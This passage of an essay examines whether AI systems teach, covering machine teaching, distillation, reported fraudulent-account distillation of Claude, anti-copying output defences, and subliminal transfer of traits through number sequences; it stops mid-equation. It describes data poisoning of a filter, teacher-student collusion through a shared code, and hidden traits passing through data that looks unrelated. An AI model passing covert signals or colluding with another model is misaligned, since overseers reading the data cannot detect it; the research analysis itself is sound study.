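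The test was probably also too strict. To estimate how much difference to expect by chance, Borchers and Shou shuffled responses across all 75 scenarios, so most of their baseline pairs were about different algebra problems. Removing a child's mistakes from the prompt therefore counted as having an effect only if it changed the advice more than switching to another child's problem would. Eleven of the fifteen p-values were above 0.9, which means that advice written with and without the information was usually more alike than the shuffled pairs, as one would expect when each real pair concerns the same equation. A better baseline would compare two responses from the same model to the same prompt. The models date from 2024, so the study's design is now more useful than its results.

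A model's explanations for different readers can differ in real but superficial ways. *ELI-Why* (2025) asked language models to explain things to readers with an elementary school, high school or graduate education. As the education level rose, the explanations grew longer and used more complex words, but their readability scores often overlapped, and GPT-4's explanations matched the intended audience only half the time. Such a model would pass the first criterion even though its explanations often didn't suit their intended readers.

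A more basic difficulty is that a model has only its input as evidence that a learner is present. If an experimenter adds the sentence "your answers will train a beginner", the model may write differently although no beginner exists. If a real student is waiting for the output but the input doesn't mention it, the model can't adapt to the student. The test can also miss adaptation that does occur. A model trained mostly on conversations may write as if for a reader even in the "nobody" setting, and then the measured difference is zero although the model adapts to readers all the time.

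The test therefore measures sensitivity to a cue. The meerkats that responded to recorded begging were also reacting to a cue, and such sensitivity doesn't rule out teaching. But the experimenter has to find out which cue matters, by varying the wording and the actual audience separately, and then check whether that cue normally accompanies real learners. If it doesn't, the change in the model's output is an odd reaction to a phrase.

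### Showing versus doing

People also adapt to learners they can't see. In *Showing versus Doing* (2016), Ho, Littman and colleagues recruited 60 people online to play a game on a grid with three possible goals. Some players earned a bonus for each correct goal they reached. The others showed a partner where the goal was, and their bonus depended on how well the partner did after seeing their moves. For two of the goals, one route made the destination clearer than another of the same length. Players who were showing took the clearer route on an average of 1.82 of every three trials, against 1.05 for those just doing the task.

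In a second experiment, another 60 people crossed a grid on which they knew that some colours of tile were safe and others lost them points. Those doing the task took efficient routes to the end, while those showing it detoured across several safe colours and sometimes looped back and forth between them. The showing group revisited squares 1.38 times on average, against 0.10 for the doing group. Such loops don't help a player finish, but they make it obvious to an observer that these colours are safe.

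Ho and colleagues explain this with a model of the demonstrator's choices. Someone doing a task favours routes that score well. Someone showing it chooses a route *j* with a probability proportional to

P(R | j)^α

where R is the true set of rules, P(R | j) is the probability that an observer would give to those rules after watching the route, and α sets how strongly the demonstrator prefers the most informative routes. The same idea explains why 2, 18 and 202 are better examples of even numbers than 2, 2 and 2, although random draws from a fixed list would produce either set equally often. In the coloured-tile experiment, the showing model fitted the players who were showing better than a standard planning model did, and the planning model better fitted those who were doing.

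This makes the first criterion more specific for AI. Besides testing whether outputs differ with and without a learner, an experimenter can predict that the outputs for a learner will rule out more of the mistakes the learner might make. Neither random variation nor a general habit of writing at greater length would produce this effect.

### Cost

For a model, the obvious costs are extra computation, such as longer answers or more rounds of checking, and a lower score on its own task. One can occur without the other. In the coloured-tile experiment, players who were showing took many more steps than those who were doing, but their total rewards did not differ because crossing safe tiles didn't reduce their score. Their extra bonus came only through the partner's success, so it doesn't count against them under the cost criterion, which concerns benefits that arrive whether or not anyone learns.

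Answer length is an especially risky measure of cost. If the people who scored a model's answers during training preferred long ones, a long explanation earned the model more reward, so the apparent cost was a benefit. It is better to measure cost as the training reward a model gave up by producing the version that helps the learner.

The cost criterion also depends on who or what bears the cost. A fixed model loses nothing by writing more, because nothing after training changes its parameters, and the developer pays for the electricity. The criterion makes most sense for the model and training loop together, because training tends to remove behaviour that lowers the reward unless something else makes up for the reduction.

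Some researchers have built the trade-off directly into artificial teachers. Grislain, Caselles-Dupré and colleagues (2023), in *Utility-Based Adaptive Teaching Strategies Using Bayesian Theory of Mind*, designed teaching agents that choose the demonstration with the highest value of

learner's reward after the demonstration − cost of giving it

where the cost grows with the demonstration's length. The learner has to find a key and open the matching door in a grid of nine rooms. The teacher doesn't know which door the learner wants or how far it can see, but it first watches the learner in a single room and estimates both.

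When the learner could see only the few squares in front of it, teachers that estimated its goal and how much it could see scored at least twice as high as teachers that ignored the learner, after a deduction for the length of the demonstration. A teacher that always showed every key and door gave the learner all the information it could need, but scored poorly because its demonstrations were so long. When the learner could see the whole grid, any demonstration was enough, and estimating the learner's goal and view helped less.

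In one condition, the teacher estimated the learner badly because it saw only the learner's first ten actions and relied on a rough assumption about how learners behave. Its net result fell by about 100% for the most short-sighted learners and 75% for the next group, and it did worse than a teacher that gave everyone the demonstration that was best on average. Adapting to a learner therefore doesn't guarantee that the learner benefits, so the first criterion can't replace the third.

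These agents meet the cost criterion only because the researchers wrote a cost term into an equation. In Leadbeater's sense, the agents are also closer to telling than to teaching, because their learners find out where some objects are in one particular grid. But the function of the agents' behaviour is unusually clear, because the quantity each agent maximises includes the learner's success.

### Learning and the matched student

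The third criterion requires a control that is missing from many informal claims about AI teachers. In an invented example, a student model solves 30% of a set of test problems. One copy of it reads the teacher's ordinary work on similar problems, written for users, and then solves 45%. The teacher tutors another copy, which then solves 60%. Teaching accounts for 15 of the 30 percentage points that the tutored copy gained over the untaught student. The other 15 are passive leakage, because they were available from work the teacher would have produced anyway. Without the copy that only read the teacher's work, teaching would seem to account for all 30.

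The matched student is the one that read the ordinary work. The subtraction is fair only if both copies start with identical parameters and get the same amount of training on the same amount of text about the same problems. Machine learning researchers can use exact copies, while biologists can only approximate this by comparing siblings, as they did with the meerkat pups.

Ho and colleagues in effect ran this control. They trained a standard algorithm for inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour, once on routes from players doing the task and once on routes from players demonstrating it. The algorithm recovered the point values of the tiles more accurately from the demonstrators' routes. It could not recognise that anyone was teaching it, so the benefit must have come from the routes themselves.

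The size of the matched difference depends on what counts as ordinary output. If developers trained a model to explain itself to everyone, its ordinary work is already instructive, so tutoring can add less. Comparing tutoring with bare answers, when the model normally gives reasons, will make the tutor look better than it is. The ordinary outputs should be what the model writes when no learner is involved.

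Noise can also make the results misleading. If each copy in the invented example answered its own set of 100 test problems, the 95% confidence interval for the 15-point difference would run from about 1 to 29 points. With 1,000 problems each, it would run from about 11 to 19. Neither interval accounts for variation between training runs, so repeating the whole experiment with several copies is worthwhile.

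The test must use problems that the teacher and student haven't discussed, because a teacher that gives away the answers will raise its student's score on the discussed problems even if the student can't solve any others. *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?* (2023) tested whether a teacher model's explanations improved a student model's answers, both on the problems explained and on later ones that were not. If the student was given the lesson only in its input and wasn't trained on it, the experimenter should also remove the lesson and test again.

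The timing of the test matters too. In *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*, Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) had people use rewards and punishments to train a simulated dog to walk home from any of four tiles. The dog started on the tile beside its door. The quickest way to train it took 11 steps on average. The trainer had to drive the dog away from home to the far tiles and then teach it to come back from each one, so a test halfway through would have shown the dog getting worse.

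### How much a teacher could add

Machine teaching is a body of theory about how much a well-chosen lesson can achieve. In *Machine Teaching*, Zhu (2015) defines it as the problem of finding the best training set for a given learning algorithm and target. The standard example, a threshold on a line, is the one Zhu (2013) used to introduce the theory in *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family*. Every number from 0 to 1 is white if it is below the threshold and black otherwise. The learner sees some of the coloured numbers and estimates that the threshold is somewhere between the highest white one and the lowest black one. Suppose its estimate has to be within 0.01 of the true threshold.

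If the examples are random, *n* of them lie about 1/(n + 1) apart on average, so the learner needs on the order of 100 before the gap around the threshold is small enough. An active learner, which can choose a number and ask for its colour, can halve the gap with each query by asking about its middle. Six queries leave a gap of 1/64, which is still too wide, but a seventh reduces it to 1/128, which is small enough. A teacher who knows the threshold needs only two examples. If the threshold is 0.3, the teacher shows that 0.295 is white and 0.305 is black.

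| Who chooses the examples | Needed for error 0.01 | Needed for error 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (random) | About 100 | About 1,000 |
| The learner | About 7 | About 10 |
| The teacher | 2 | 2 |

In this example, the learner with random data is the matched student. It ends up with the same knowledge as the taught student but takes longer, and the biologists' criterion counts faster learning as a benefit of teaching. An experimenter who gave both students unlimited data and compared their final scores would find no benefit from the teacher, so the experimenter has to compare them while they are learning, after equal numbers of examples.

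Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, state the general problem as choosing a set of examples D that minimises

TeachingRisk(θ̂) + η · TeachingCost(D)

where θ̂ is what the learner's algorithm produces from D, the risk measures how far that is from what the teacher wants, and η sets how much the cost matters. The 2013 version includes a case in which the best lesson is no lesson, because each example costs more than it gains. A capable teacher that does nothing for a student may simply be in that position.

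The figure of two examples assumes that the teacher knows exactly how the learner learns, and a small error about this can spoil a lesson. Zhu and colleagues describe a learner that always shrinks its estimates towards zero, so the teacher must exaggerate to teach it the value 1. A teacher who expects mild shrinkage gives an example pointing to 2, but if the shrinkage is twice as strong as expected, the learner settles on 2/3. Chuang and colleagues similarly found that people trained a simulated dog reasonably well only when it learned fast from each reward and gave little weight to later ones, although an ideal teacher could train every version of the dog equally quickly. A low score with one student may therefore reflect a poor match between teacher and student, so the test should include several kinds of student.

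Machine teaching also defines "teacher" more broadly than biologists do. In this theory, someone who corrupts a spam filter by sending it carefully designed emails is a teacher, and the filter is the student. The attacker changes their behaviour for the filter, goes to some trouble, and gets it to learn exactly what they intended. For an AI system, whether the third criterion is met therefore depends on who chose the test, since the same filter has improved on the attacker's test and got worse on the owner's. A high score shows that the student learned the lesson, whether or not the lesson was desirable.

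Zhu and colleagues also discuss collusion, in which teacher and learner share a code. They could agree, for example, that the fifth example on a list stands for the fifth possible answer. The teacher could then convey the answer by picking a single example, whatever it contained. If a lesson works remarkably well, a useful check for collusion is to give the same lesson to a student of a different design, which wouldn't know the code.

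### Swapping the student's replies

Another test shows whether the teacher uses the student's replies. The experimenter runs two tutoring sessions on the same problems, with one student much weaker than the other, and passes the weak student's replies to the strong student's teacher. If the lessons become simpler, the teacher is responding to the replies, but if they don't change, any gradual increase in difficulty followed a fixed schedule. This test is equivalent to the meerkat playback experiment and is far easier to run with text.

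Some artificial teachers would certainly adapt their choices to a different learner. *Curriculum Design for Teaching via Demonstrations* (Yengera, Devidze and colleagues, 2021) describes a teacher that inspects the learner's current policy, its rule for choosing actions, before every demonstration. For each possible demonstration, the teacher divides the probability that it would act that way by the probability that the learner would, then shows the demonstration with the highest ratio.

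The experimenter can also use the swap to measure how much the adjustment helps, by checking how much less the student learns from lessons meant for someone else. Both students need to be answering the same questions, because a teacher that gets an answer to a question it never asked may change course simply because the exchange makes no sense. A teacher that ignores the replies may still be teaching. For example, the two examples around the threshold are as good a lesson as the theory allows, and the teacher can prepare them in advance.

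### Function

Biologists have to infer what selection favoured from indirect signs, but a developer can look up what training rewarded. Helping students learn is part of the function of the resulting behaviour if training rewarded a student's later test scores, but not if it rewarded only users' approval.

The written reward is only a starting point. Dafoe and colleagues point out that training a teacher is hard because no one can evaluate its performance until the student has learned, which may be long after the lesson. Developers therefore have a reason to reward something they can measure at once, such as whether an explanation looks clear to a reader, and the resulting model will be good at producing explanations that look clear. A model also picks up much of its manner of explaining during pretraining, from text by people who were teaching, although pretraining doesn't reward helping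 anyone learn. It seems best to say that such a model has inherited the form of teaching, and to look for evidence of the function in later stages of training. Outsiders will often have no access to the training records.

When the records are missing or ambiguous, an experiment inspired by Kenton and colleagues' definition can help. Researchers train two copies of a small model with the same reward. One copy explains things to a student that can learn from the explanations, and the other to a student whose parameters never change. If both copies learn to explain equally well, something other than the student's learning reinforced the explanations. Hoppitt and colleagues reasoned in the same way about parental feeding, but they couldn't breed a line of birds whose chicks were unable to learn.

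## Distillation: training a student on a fixed model's outputs

In distillation, a student can learn a great deal from a teacher that does nothing specifically to help it. The developers do not have to change the teacher. They only need its outputs, which can contain much more information than the answers alone.

### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Before a language model writes the next piece of text, it computes a score for every piece it could write. A formula called the softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

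p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

where z(i) is the score of option i, the sum runs over all the options, and T is a number called the temperature. A higher temperature brings the probabilities closer together but leaves their order unchanged.

Suppose a teacher completing the sentence "The capital of Australia is" gives Canberra a score of 5, Sydney 2 and Lisbon 0.

| Temperature | Canberra | Sydney | Lisbon |
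|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.16 |

(The first row adds up to slightly more than 1 because of rounding.) An answer key would record only that Canberra is right, but the teacher's probabilities also show that Sydney is a better wrong answer than Lisbon. The higher temperature makes this easier to learn, because the probabilities of the two wrong answers then differ by 0.11 instead of 0.04.

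The student computes its own probabilities at the same temperature, and a loss measures how far they are from the teacher's. The usual choice is the KL divergence,

KL(teacher ‖ student) = Σ p_teacher(i) · log [p_teacher(i) / p_student(i)]

which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. To reduce it, the training algorithm raises or lowers each of the student's scores in proportion to the teacher's probability minus the student's. A student that knows nothing about Australia gives each city a probability of 0.33. An answer key would push Canberra up by 0.67 and the other two down by 0.33 each. With the teacher's probabilities at temperature 4, the pushes are +0.24 for Canberra, −0.06 for Sydney and −0.17 for Lisbon, so the student starts to rank the wrong answers from the very first adjustment.

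Developers can also skip the probabilities and train the student to predict text that the teacher has written. *A Good Self-Teacher Meets the Student Where They Are* (Ardywibowo, Dalal and Jiao, 2026) traces training on probabilities to Hinton and colleagues in 2015 and training on sampled text to Kim and Rush in 2016. Sampled text carries less information per example, since it contains only the option that the teacher picked. At temperature 1, the teacher in the example would write "Lisbon" about once in 157 attempts, so a student would need many samples to learn how the teacher ranks it. But anyone who can read the teacher's answers can use this method, even without access to its probabilities.

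### Whether anyone is teaching

A fixed teacher assigns the same output probabilities to a given input whether its answer goes to a customer, into a student's training data or nowhere. It therefore fails the first criterion by construction, however much the student improves. If the teacher's own training rewarded only users' approval, it also fails the function condition, as parental feeding does.

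The input might ask for something instructive, such as a worked solution with every step explained. The teacher then writes better material for a student. But it would write the same for any user who typed the same request, so whoever wrote the request adapted the material to the student.

One reply is that the developer is the teacher. In *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑*, the journalist 林 (2026) gives the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which used its R1 model to generate data and then trained smaller models on it. DeepSeek produced this data for the smaller models, paid for the computing, and benefited only if they learned. If they learned more than they would have from R1's ordinary answers, DeepSeek meets all three criteria, and the function is clear from DeepSeek's purpose.

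R1 is still not a teacher in the biologists' sense, although the reply is correct about DeepSeek. When experimenters taught naive black rats to strip pine cones by giving them a series of partly stripped ones, the experimenters were the teachers, not the cones. If the smaller models had got worse, DeepSeek would presumably have changed the data, while R1 would have kept giving the same answers to the same requests. R1 and a training loop together don't count as a teacher either, because in ordinary distillation no loop updates the teacher model.

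### Scoring the student's own attempts

A student that trains only on a teacher's text practises continuing good text. When it works alone, it has to continue its own text, which may already contain mistakes. Developers address this with on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher scores it.

At each point in the student's attempt, the teacher computes how probable it would have made the piece that the student wrote. The training signal for that piece is

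log p_teacher − log p_student

and a positive value makes the student more likely to write the piece again in the same place. If the student wrote "therefore" with a probability of 0.4 and the teacher would have given it 0.1, the signal is −1.39. If the teacher would have given it 0.8, the signal is +0.69.

Averaged over the student's choices, this signal is the negative of the KL divergence with the two models swapped. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) write out both versions of the divergence in *PIVOT*. The original, forward KL, weights each option by the teacher's probability, so it mainly penalises the student for assigning low probability to options the teacher rates as likely. The swapped version, reverse KL, weights each option by the student's probability, so it mainly penalises the student for writing things to which the teacher assigns low probability.

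The student gets a signal at every step instead of a single score for its final answer, and this can help a lot. In *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on mathematics problems. On-policy distillation from a larger model raised its average accuracy on eight benchmarks from 22.5% to 39.4%, while reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers raised it to 30.8%.

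On-policy distillation is a harder case for the criteria because the teacher's output now depends on what the student writes. The teacher scores a weak student's attempt differently from a strong student's, so it would pass the test in which an experimenter swaps the two students' replies. But each score is only the probability that the teacher would have written that token at that point, so a passage would get the same scores whether it came from a student, a textbook or the teacher itself.

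Biologists say that meerkats teach, even though a meerkat's rule for responding to begging calls could be as fixed as the teacher model in distillation. But an adult meerkat changes how it handles prey when there are pups to feed, and the pups' learning helps to explain why selection favoured this. A distillation teacher has no special behaviour for students. It estimates the next piece of text, as it does for every user, and it acquired that ability before there was a student.

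There is also evidence that a rule acquired for other purposes doesn't always suit a student. Yang and colleagues examined an attempt at a number puzzle in which the student had made an early error. The fixed teacher's probabilities were repeatedly split between "Wait", which would begin a correction, and words such as "So", which would continue the faulty reasoning, so the student received a contradictory training signal. Even where the teacher favoured a correction, the rest of the training text was still the student's failed attempt, which didn't show how the correction would have gone.

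Their remedy was to let the teacher write part of the attempt. The student begins, the teacher takes over for a limited stretch, and the student finishes. On the game Minesweeper, the student later solved 19.3% of problems if it had written the first 512 pieces before the teacher took over, and 14.8% if the teacher had begun. This was not simply because the later stretch of an attempt contains more useful material. When the researchers replaced the student's opening with one written by the teacher, performance fell substantially, although the teacher was the stronger player. Starting from the student's own work does seem to matter. (Waiting until 2,048 pieces was worse than letting the teacher begin, partly because attempts more often ran out of room.)

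The teacher in this study was a fixed model, although the intervention looks much like tutoring. Yang and colleagues decided when the model would intervene and for how long, and it continued the student's text as it would any other text.

### Training the teacher to suit the student

In work from October 2026, several groups also changed the teacher itself. Ma and colleagues found that a 4-billion-parameter teacher solved 57.8% of problems from scratch but only 53.7% when it had to continue from the student's partial reasoning. They then trained one copy of the teacher with ordinary reinforcement learning on whole problems. They gave another copy unfinished attempts by the student, which it could not delete or rewrite, and rewarded it if its continuation reached the correct answer. Finally, they froze each teacher and used it to train students.

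| Teacher | Solves alone | Solves from the student's partial work | Its student, trained on scores only | Its student, when the teacher also writes passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.8% | 53.7% | 40.0% | 45.3% |
| Trained on whole problems | 61.6% | 54.2% | 39.4% | 45.4% |
| Trained on the student's partial work | 60.2% | 56.7% | 41.3% | 47.7% |

Ordinary training improved the teacher's own problem-solving by 3.8 percentage points, but its students gained practically nothing. Training on partial work produced a slightly weaker solver whose students did about 2 points better. Differences of this size could be noise in a single run, but the advantage in the last column held up across three runs, averaging 47.4% against 45.2%. The same teacher also helped a smaller student whose attempts it had never seen, so some of what it learned must be useful for more than one student.

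Unlike a fixed teacher, the third teacher changed because of a student. It gave up no reward, even though it scores 1.4 points lower than the second teacher when solving problems alone. Its training rewarded it in full for each correct continuation, whether or not any student learned from it.

The evidence on function is just as mixed. The student's parameters did not change while the teacher was training, so the student's learning cannot have reinforced the teacher's new behaviour. Ma and colleagues chose the reward because they expected it to help students, which again makes the developers the clearest candidates for the role of teacher. Training rewarded the model for correctly finishing other people's work. This skill is useful in a tutor, but also in an assistant that takes over a half-finished calculation.

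Ardywibowo and colleagues ask what probabilities a teacher would need to assign for distillation to improve a particular student. Their answer explains how a better solver can be a worse teacher. In an invented example, a student can continue with either a routine calculation or a clever shortcut, and takes each half the time. It reaches the right answer 60% of the time after the routine calculation, but only 20% of the time after the shortcut, because it doesn't know how to follow it up. An expert nearly always takes the shortcut and nearly always succeeds. Distilling the expert at this step makes the student take the shortcut more often, so the student's success rate drops from 40% towards 20%, at least until it has learned the rest of the method.

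Ardywibowo and colleagues show that distillation pushes the student in the same direction as reinforcement learning on the student's own success would, provided that the teacher's probability for each step *a* is

teacher(a) = student(a) · exp(A(a)/β) / Z

A(a) is how much better the student does after taking step a than it does on average, β controls how closely the teacher stays to the student, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. In the example, A is +0.2 for the routine step and −0.2 for the shortcut. With β = 0.2, the ideal teacher for this student gives the routine step a probability of 0.88 and the shortcut 0.12, although an expert working alone would prefer the shortcut. As the student improves, the values of A change, and so does the ideal teacher.

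Their training method, JOLT, approximates this. The teacher is the same model as the student, but with extra information such as a verified solution. Training rewards the teacher for succeeding and penalises it for departing from what the student would do without that information. The penalty discourages the teacher from jumping straight to an answer the student could not reach. On a standard set of mathematics problems, JOLT matched the accuracy of ordinary reinforcement learning while generating one-thirteenth as much text, and it had higher average accuracy than other forms of distillation.

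JOLT's penalty comes closer to meeting the cost criterion than anything in Ma and colleagues' method, because the teacher gives up some of its own success so that the student can learn from it. JOLT's function is also closer to teaching, because its objective comes from an analysis of what improves the student. However, to make the method practical, Ardywibowo and colleagues replaced the student's success with the teacher's in the formula, and the mathematical guarantee does not cover the combined training. It is also debatable whether the model is helping *another* to learn, because teacher and student share one set of parameters.

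A third approach keeps adjusting a separate teacher while the student trains. In Co-RA, a method from *Residual Advantage* (Chen and Pang, 2026), an automatic checker marks the student's attempts, and the algorithm makes the teacher more likely to produce the successful ones and less likely to produce the failures. The teacher's next scores reflect these changes. Compared with a frozen teacher, this raised the student's average accuracy by 1.0 to 1.5 points in four settings. The share of problems that the student solved at least once in eight tries rose in two settings and fell in the other two.

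Co-RA's teacher would turn out differently with a different student, so the teacher and the loop together respond to the learner. But the checker rewards correct attempts, and a student that never improved would still supply the teacher with training material. None of the three methods makes the teacher's reward depend on how much the student has learned.

### Copying through a public interface

Because AI companies sell access to their models over the internet, an outsider can save a model's answers and train a student on them. Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, regards distillation as legitimate in itself and uses it to improve its own models, but objects when competitors distil Claude against its terms of service. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts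 and attributes them to the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) gives much larger figures.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
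| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

In June, Anthropic had put Alibaba's total between April and June at nearly 29 million, according to *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026). *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports a similar complaint from OpenAI, which alleged wide-scale distillation by Moonshot at the end of September.

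None of the three companies that Anthropic named in February had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. 林 writes that after the September report, Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg and DeepSeek had not answered a request sent outside office hours. China's commerce ministry had already called similar accusations by US agencies groundless and accused the United States of trying to monopolise the AI industry.

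Alibaba did not answer the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*. But Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote Tian Feng, who formerly headed a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Tian describes distillation as common practice across the industry and the accusation as anxiety about losing technological hegemony. The first point is true, and Anthropic agrees with it, but it doesn't address the fraudulent accounts. (Anthropic's September report also accuses SenseTime of training on purchased transcripts of conversations with Claude.)

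The US government said in July that Moonshot had built its Kimi K3 model with Anthropic's technology. Researchers interviewed by Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, raised a stronger objection, pointing out that evidence was lacking. In February, Anthropic had said that it traced an earlier campaign to Moonshot by matching request data to the public profiles of senior staff, and its September report describes how Moonshot collected Claude's answers. These accounts make the copying itself fairly credible, though Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and outsiders can't inspect its records.

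The number of exchanges doesn't measure how much the students learned. Applying the third criterion would require a matched student, such as a version of Kimi trained in the same way but without Claude's answers. Anthropic says that in its own research, distillation produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than these companies collected, but it gives no figures. The copied material therefore probably helped, but we don't know by how much. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* points out that the disclosures also don't establish how far China's AI sector as a whole relies on distillation.

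For the first criterion, the most telling detail in Anthropic's account is that Moonshot passed its own customers' questions to Claude. It did so almost 300,000 times in ten days, showed the customers Claude's answers as if they came from Kimi, and saved at least some of them for training. This is a nearly pure case of passive leakage, because Claude was answering real people's questions and nothing in the input suggested that a student would see the answers.

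Other requests had more influence on what Claude wrote. Some asked it to write out its reasoning step by step, which is better material for a student than an answer alone. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against criteria to produce rewards for reinforcement learning. This is close to on-policy distillation, and the same conclusion applies, since Claude would have graded the answers the same way for a teacher marking homework.

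All the adaptation in these cases came from the student's side. When Anthropic released a new model in the middle of MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours. If anyone was teaching MiniMax's student, it was MiniMax, using answers from a model whose developer was trying to stop the copying. The copying company also chooses what its student learns, and Anthropic warns that the company is unlikely to reproduce the model's safeguards along with its abilities.

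### Outputs that copies learn less from

Much of the defence against copying consists of finding and banning accounts, but developers have also begun to change their models' outputs. In February, Anthropic said it was working on safeguards to make outputs less useful for distillation without making them worse for legitimate customers. By September, Claude was summarising its reasoning before it responded, to make transcripts less useful for training another model.

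This is a change in behaviour made because of a learner, and it has a disadvantage, since honest customers who would like to check the full reasoning get only the summary. It would therefore meet the first two criteria if they were carelessly worded. But it isn't teaching, because its function is to make the learner learn less, just as the adult meerkats that blocked young onlookers from the food apparatus weren't teaching them.

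Claude gives everyone a summary of its reasoning because it usually can't tell a copier from a customer. An experimenter who compared its answers to copiers with its answers to customers would find no difference, and might conclude that copiers had no effect on its behaviour. As with the honeybee that dances without an audience, the experimenter would learn more by comparing settings, to see whether the model shows its full reasoning where no outsider could collect it.

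One subtler alteration that researchers have explored is to keep the model's first choice and distort the rest. In the example of the Australian capital, a defender could swap the scores of Sydney and Lisbon. A customer who wanted the most likely answer would still get Canberra, with a probability of 0.95 at temperature 1. But a student trained on the probabilities at temperature 4 would learn that Lisbon (0.27) is a better guess than Sydney (0.16). This only works against copiers who can see the scores, and most see only text.

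For text, the equivalent is to choose, from wordings that serve the user about equally well, those from which a student would learn less. The defender doesn't have the copier's student, so it has to estimate the effect with a stand-in. This is the machine-teaching problem with the aim reversed, and it requires more attention to the learner than any fixed teacher gives. Like a carefully designed lesson, the altered text may work poorly if the real student learns differently from the stand-in. Testing this again requires a matched comparison, between students trained on the altered and the original answers, followed by a check that customers are no worse off.

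## Hidden traits passed on through unrelated data

Developers usually distil a model to pass on its abilities, and they choose the training data accordingly, but the student can also acquire traits of its teacher that no reader would find in the data. If a developer tells a model to love owls and has it write lists of numbers, a copy of the model that trains on those lists may start to name the owl as its favourite animal. AI researchers call this subliminal learning. The term "hidden trait transmission" describes the same effect without suggesting that there is a message. Although the student clearly changes, it is much less certain that the teacher does anything to cause the change.

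### The basic experiment

Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (June 2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues studied it in models whose parameters anyone can download, mainly Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, which has 7 billion parameters. They gave the model a system prompt saying that it loved a certain animal and thought about that animal all the time. Then they asked it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers, such as 378, 232, 489, 550.

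They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators, and kept 10,000 examples. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of Qwen on these examples without showing it the animal prompt. Finally, they asked this student about its favourite animal in 50 wordings, 100 times each, and counted the answers that contained the animal's name.

Before training, 8.9% of the student's answers mentioned a wolf. This rose to 50.4% after training on numbers from a teacher with the wolf prompt, when the student had the same ordinary system prompt during training and testing. Searching for "wolf" is a crude measure because it misses "wolverine", which students of the wolf teacher often chose. The effect also varies by animal, and Nief and colleagues found none for dolphins.

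Comparing the student only with an untrained model does not show whether training on any numbers would have had the same effect. Several later studies therefore also train a control student on the output of a teacher without the trait.

### How numbers can carry a preference

With an animal prompt, the teacher assigns slightly different probabilities to the next number than it would without one. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, show that these differences are enough, in principle, to identify the prompt. If a model with some candidate prompt has to predict the teacher's answers, then

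average loss = constant + average KL(teacher with its own prompt ‖ model with the candidate prompt)

The last term is zero if the candidate is the teacher's own prompt, so with unlimited, unfiltered data no other prompt can predict the numbers better. Hu and colleagues used this to search for the prompt behind datasets for four animals, and 18 of the 20 prompts they recovered named the right animal. The numbers therefore contain information about the trait, although a person reading them would not notice it.

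It is harder to explain why a student that learns to predict the numbers also starts naming the animal. Zur and colleagues proposed that some tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, are entangled. A model computes the scores for all its tokens from a much smaller set of internal values, so it can't raise the score of "owl" without also raising a few unrelated ones, perhaps "087". A teacher that favours owls then writes "087" more often, and a student that learns to do the same also becomes more likely to write "owl". This can't be the whole explanation, because Schrodi and colleagues found that traits still pass to students that train only on tokens without such links.

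Schrodi and colleagues pointed instead to divergence tokens, the few points in a sequence where teachers with different favourite animals would write different numbers. If researchers exclude those points from training, the effect disappears. This shows where the signal is in the data, but not how training on it gives the student a preference.

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation for that step. Each layer of a language model passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next layer. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to the activations to change the model's behaviour in a particular way. Blank and colleagues computed one by subtracting the model's average activations with a neutral prompt from its average activations with a cat prompt.

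When this vector was added to a teacher with no cat prompt, the teacher's numbers still passed on the preference. Keeping the prompt but removing the vector's effect stopped almost all of the transfer. The students' activations had shifted in a direction similar to the vector, and undoing that shift removed more than half of the preference.

On this account, a single shift in the activations makes the model favour cats and also slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student can reproduce the numbers by acquiring the shift, which also gives it the preference. This would explain why the effect is usually weak or absent when teacher and student have different base models, since the same preference corresponds to a different shift in each. When Blank and colleagues steered the model OLMo with its own vectors for various traits, it became worse at predicting the numbers that Qwen had written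 under the corresponding prompts. They also predicted which of 16 animals would transfer from how well each vector worked on an untrained model (a correlation of 0.75).

Some teachers get their trait from fine-tuning instead of a prompt. Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026), in *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models*, describe what happens to the parameters in that case. Suppose that fine-tuning moved the teacher a distance ε from the base model in the direction Δ, and that training on unrelated data moves a student by δ from the same starting point. The student's squared distance from the teacher changes by

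|δ|² − 2ε(δ · Δ)

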